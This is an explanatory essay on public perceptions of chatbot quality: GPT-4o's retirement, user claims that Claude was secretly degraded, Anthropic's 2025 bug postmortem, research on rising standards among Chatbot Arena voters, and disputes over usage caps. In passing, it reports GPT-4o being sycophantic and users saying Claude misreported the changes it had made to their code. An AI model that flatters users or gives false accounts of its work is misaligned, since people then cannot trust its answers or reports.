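It is difficult to credit GPT-5.1 with much of the improvement in opinion, because the 46 days before its release began with Turley's confirmation on 27 September and included the scare over medical and legal advice. Opinion might have improved once those disputes died down even if OpenAI had released nothing.

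OpenAI's best argument for overriding users is that what people like can be bad for them. Thumbs-up ratings probably helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, and in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people preferred a full answer even when they were playing someone with a bad motive. A suicidal teenager who feels most comfortable with GPT-4o may be choosing the model least likely to detect the danger.

That argument justifies stepping in when someone appears to be at risk. It is much weaker for emotional topics in general, such as a widow talking about her husband, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August without warning people who used it for work. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it permanently retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

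OpenAI could also protect vulnerable users without leaving everyone else to ask which model they are talking to, by displaying a notice when it switches models. The drawback is that some people in danger might reword their messages until they got GPT-4o back. But without a notice, a user who has chosen GPT-4o can easily mistake another model's answers for a change in GPT-4o itself.

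## Claims that models were made worse, and disputes over usage limits

A user who thinks Claude has become worse at programming since last week usually has only its answers as evidence. Three things could explain such a complaint on r/ClaudeAI. Anthropic may have changed the service on purpose, for example by making the model reason for less time. The software that runs the model may have developed a fault. Or the service may be unchanged, and the user may have come to expect more of it. Only a deliberate and secret change would count as nerfing.

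Users complained that models were getting worse before Claude became popular. In the second half of 2023, they accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied any major changes. But models do sometimes change under the same name. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier research showing that ChatGPT's underlying model handled several tasks differently in June 2023 than it had in March.

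### Claude 3.5 Sonnet in August 2024

In August 2024, a user posted on r/ClaudeAI that Claude "absolutely got dumbed down recently". The user wrote that it now forgot tasks quickly and struggled with basic coding, and that they had cancelled their subscription. Many others agreed, according to The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not*. The user wanted Anthropic to investigate because "too many people are agreeing with me in the comments".

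That agreement is weaker evidence than it seemed to the poster, because people who had noticed nothing wrong had little reason to open the thread. Still, a real fault would also lead many people to report similar trouble in the same week.

Anthropic's Alex Albert replied on 26 August, denying any change to the model or the software that runs it. In the longer extract that Willison quotes, Albert also said that an initial investigation had found no "widespread issues". Albert asked users to press the thumbs-down button on bad answers and to report anything they could reproduce. Anthropic also began publishing its system prompts, which let users check a part of the service that Albert's denial had not covered.

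Albert's reply is good evidence that Anthropic didn't deliberately change the model, because its staff would know if they had, but it is much weaker evidence that there was no fault. A year later, a fault affected about 0.8% of requests to a Claude model for more than three weeks before that share grew, and Anthropic's tests missed it. An initial search for widespread problems could easily have missed a fault that small in 2024 too.

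Anthropic had denied similar complaints in April 2024, and some users later said that performance had returned to normal. Anthropic may have fixed a problem without announcing it, but the apparent recovery could also be due to chance, because people complain after an unusually bad run of answers and the next run is usually better.

### The faults of August and September 2025

Complaints built up again from late August 2025, mostly about programming. One Reddit user wrote that Claude had become "significantly dumber" and had ignored its own plan. Others said it lied about the changes it had made to their code, as The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025) reported. Some suspected Anthropic of throttling the model, while others thought it had switched to a quantized version, a compressed copy that is cheaper to run and can be less reliable. Sceptics blamed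 the users, since models tend to lose track in long conversations and a program gets harder to work on as it grows.

On 9 September, Anthropic confirmed that it had found two bugs, thanked users for reports that had helped it find them, and said that it never intentionally degrades its models. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), published on 17 September, described a third bug and gave a much fuller explanation.

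| Fault | Models and dates | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; main fix on 4 September, last fixes by 18 September | Worse answers, often for a whole conversation |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, syntax errors in code |
| Faulty choice of the next word | Haiku 3.5, 26 August to 5 September; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Poor answers that came and went |

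The routing fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started mistakenly sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers the company was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words). On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic between machines, and the share of misrouted requests rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

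The effect varied between users. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so one programmer could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. People who disagreed online about whether Claude had got worse could all have been describing their own experience accurately.

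The other two faults affected how Claude chooses its words. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one of the most likely. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. An optimisation meant to speed up the process then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai characters appeared in English answers.

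The last fault arose in the step that narrows the choice to the most likely tokens. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method for this and accepted that it might make mistakes among unlikely tokens. But a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the method discard the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the problem. Engineers removed it on 26 August because they believed they had fixed the cause. The bug then appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

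### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic's tests didn't detect the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, such as one wrong word, and may still complete a test correctly. The company also hadn't been running its quality tests continuously on the systems that served customers, where the routing fault occurred.

Anthropic's privacy rules made the faults harder to find because they limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially ones that nobody had submitted as feedback (Willison, 2025). The three faults also produced different symptoms on different machines, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

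Some outsiders thought Anthropic's testing was poor. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who noted that there seemed to be no unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. The published test for the compiler bug only printed its results for someone to read. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them on its live systems.

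### What users got right, and what Anthropic denied

Users were right that quality had fallen, and their reports helped Anthropic find out why. But Anthropic denied the alleged motive, saying that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load".

The faults are fairly consistent with that denial. Inserting Thai characters into English answers saves no money, and Anthropic gave up a little efficiency when it replaced the approximate method with an exact one. Yet two of the three faults arose in code meant to make the model run faster. Users who suspected cost-cutting were probably wrong about Anthropic's intentions, but they had a point that efforts to run a model cheaply can make its answers worse. Nobody outside the company can inspect its servers, so believing its account of its motives still depends partly on trust.

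Anthropic made that trust harder to keep by announcing fixes before they were complete. On 9 September it said that the Sonnet 4 routing bug had ended on 4 September, but the fix didn't reach every system until 18 September. Rahimzadeh and colleagues paraphrase a post whose author complained that Anthropic had closed its incident reports while Claude Code was still performing badly. The poster may have been right, depending on which service they used.

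The postmortem doesn't confirm every complaint, though. Roughly 70% of Claude Code users had no messages sent to the wrong server. Some of them will have run into the other two faults, but others probably had trouble because their conversations were too long or their code was messy.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new round of complaints about Claude Code to three product changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. Anthropic had deliberately lowered the default, giving up some quality for speed, but had announced the change inside the product.

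### How an unchanged model can seem to get worse

Chen and colleagues tested whether people grow harder to please even when a model stays the same. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for one answer, call it a tie or say both are bad. The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations can't affect it.

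The researchers kept only votes between models with fixed versions, which were either dated releases that the company promises not to alter, such as gpt-4-0613, or models that anyone can download. This left 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They compared earlier and later votes on the same pair of models to see whether opinion changed even though the models hadn't.

In fourteen pairs of models that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Across all the pairs, the share rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month.

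The researchers describe the choice with a simple rule. A voter rejects both answers when

max(q₁, q₂) < r

where q₁ and q₂ are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees them, and r is the lowest quality the voter will accept. Suppose someone would give the answers 6 and 5 out of 10 and will accept anything from 5 upwards. They vote for the better answer. Some months later they have got used to stronger models and want at least a 7. They now reject both answers, although neither has changed and they still think the same one is better.

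The voting in 2024 looked much like this. "Both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, but when people chose an answer, the stronger model won as often at the end as at the start. If voters had simply become careless, the stronger model's share of wins would have moved towards half. The ranking was less stable in 2023, when there were far fewer votes and the stronger model's share fell for several months.

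A change in who was voting doesn't explain the trend, because the same voters became harsher over time, as far as the researchers could track them by internet address. Newcomers also started out harsher the later they arrived, which makes sense if they had already used better AI elsewhere. Harder questions don't seem to explain the trend either, since the rise was still 1.3 points a month on easy English prompts. But the data didn't include the text of the prompts, so the researchers' checks could have missed some change in what people asked. The researchers also can't tell whether voters wanted more from an answer or had just become better at spotting its flaws.

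Chatbot Arena's models had meanwhile become much better. The researchers estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet across all votes, people rejected both answers 19.4% of the time at the start and 20.6% at the end.

Rising standards could account for some of the complaints about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in August 2024, when the model was about two months old. Among dated OpenAI and Anthropic models, rejections rose by 1.41 points a month, or about three per hundred votes over two months. In a forum with tens of thousands of members, that could produce quite a few sincere complaints about a model that hadn't changed. But such a gradual rise is a poor explanation for a sudden collapse from one week to the next.

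An average of these votes can't show whether a particular complaint is mistaken. The people who complained in August 2025 had probably become pickier too, but Claude really was malfunctioning. The votes also come from people who enjoy comparing chatbots and mostly judge answers to single questions, whereas many of the complaints were about long programming sessions.

A user who wants better evidence can save some prompts with their answers, later run each prompt several times, and have someone compare the old and new answers without knowing which is which. Checking for similar changes in other models also helps. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the trend in votes on other models, the average rise for each model fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. By the same logic, a wave of complaints about Claude alone is stronger evidence of a problem at Anthropic than a wave that also includes ChatGPT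 and Gemini.

### The Max plan and the weekly caps

Arguments about usage limits were different because nobody disputed that the limits existed. In April 2025, Anthropic introduced the Max plan, which cost $100 a month for five times the usage of the $20 Pro plan, or $200 for twenty times. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found complaints about the plan's pricing in posts about Claude that spring. Complaints about prices and limits kept growing after Claude 4 came out in May, even as opinion of the model improved.

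On 28 July, Anthropic announced weekly caps that would start on 28 August and apply on top of the limits that reset every five hours. It said that some subscribers were running Claude Code around the clock and others were sharing or reselling accounts, which strained the service for everyone. It expected the caps to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, acknowledged "capacity and reliability problems throughout much of July and August" in a statement quoted by InfoQ. On a fixed-price plan with no usage limit, light users also subsidize the heaviest ones.

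The case against the caps is strongest for people who had followed the rules. Max subscribers had bought the plan to use Claude heavily. A five-hour limit interrupts a programmer's work for an afternoon at worst, but a weekly one can stop it for days. The percentage of subscribers affected is also a poor measure of the harm, because a cap on heavy use affects the people who rely on the product most. The dispute continued after the caps began. One Max subscriber, writing outside Reddit that autumn, thought the limits on Opus 4.1 had become much lower since Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5.

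The timing also made claims of nerfing easier to believe. The caps took effect the day before the traffic change that sent many more requests to the wrong servers, so a subscriber could have run into a new limit and a worse Claude in the same weekend. Anthropic also admitted it was short of capacity, so users could reasonably suspect that it was saving computing power in both cases, even if the postmortem better explains the bad answers.

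Users can also reach their limits sooner without any change of policy. In 2026, the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning also made Claude Code reprocess text that it would normally have kept in temporary storage. Anthropic believes this is why some users' limits ran out faster than they expected. It reset the limits for all subscribers on 23 April.

### Opinion around each Claude release

The faults and the caps also affect how to interpret opinions of the models released that year. Most of the posts that Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared around each release came from r/ClaudeAI.

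| Release | Posts before | Posts after | Change in positive share (pp) | Change in negative share (pp) | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 88 | 634 | +4.2 | −9.2 | No |
| Claude 3.5 | 397 | 825 | +4.7 | −4.9 | No |
| Claude 3.7 | 944 | 1,609 | +0.3 | −0.5 | No |
| Claude 4 | 1,058 | 3,128 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Yes |
| Claude 4.1 | 3,371 | 2,695 | −0.5 | +6.4 | Yes |
| Claude 4.5 | 2,695 | 2,206 | +4.0 | −7.7 | Yes |

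Claude 4.1 came out on 5 August 2025, the day the routing fault began. The 55 days after its release include all three faults and the start of the weekly caps. "Performance Decline Perception" grew more than any other theme, by 6.8 percentage points, and 80% of its posts were negative. The researchers connect this with a fault in Opus 4.1 that Anthropic had acknowledged. The rise in negative posts is therefore a poor measure of what people thought of Claude 4.1 when it was working properly.

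Claude 4.5 benefited from following such a bad period. Adding the two changes together gives a fairer comparison with the weeks before Claude 4.1:

Negative posts: +6.4 − 7.7 = −1.3 percentage points

Positive posts: −0.5 + 4.0 = +3.5 percentage points

Most of the fall in negative posts after Claude 4.5 therefore only brought them back to their early-summer level. The rise in positive posts is better evidence that people liked the new model, because the positive share had hardly dropped beforehand.
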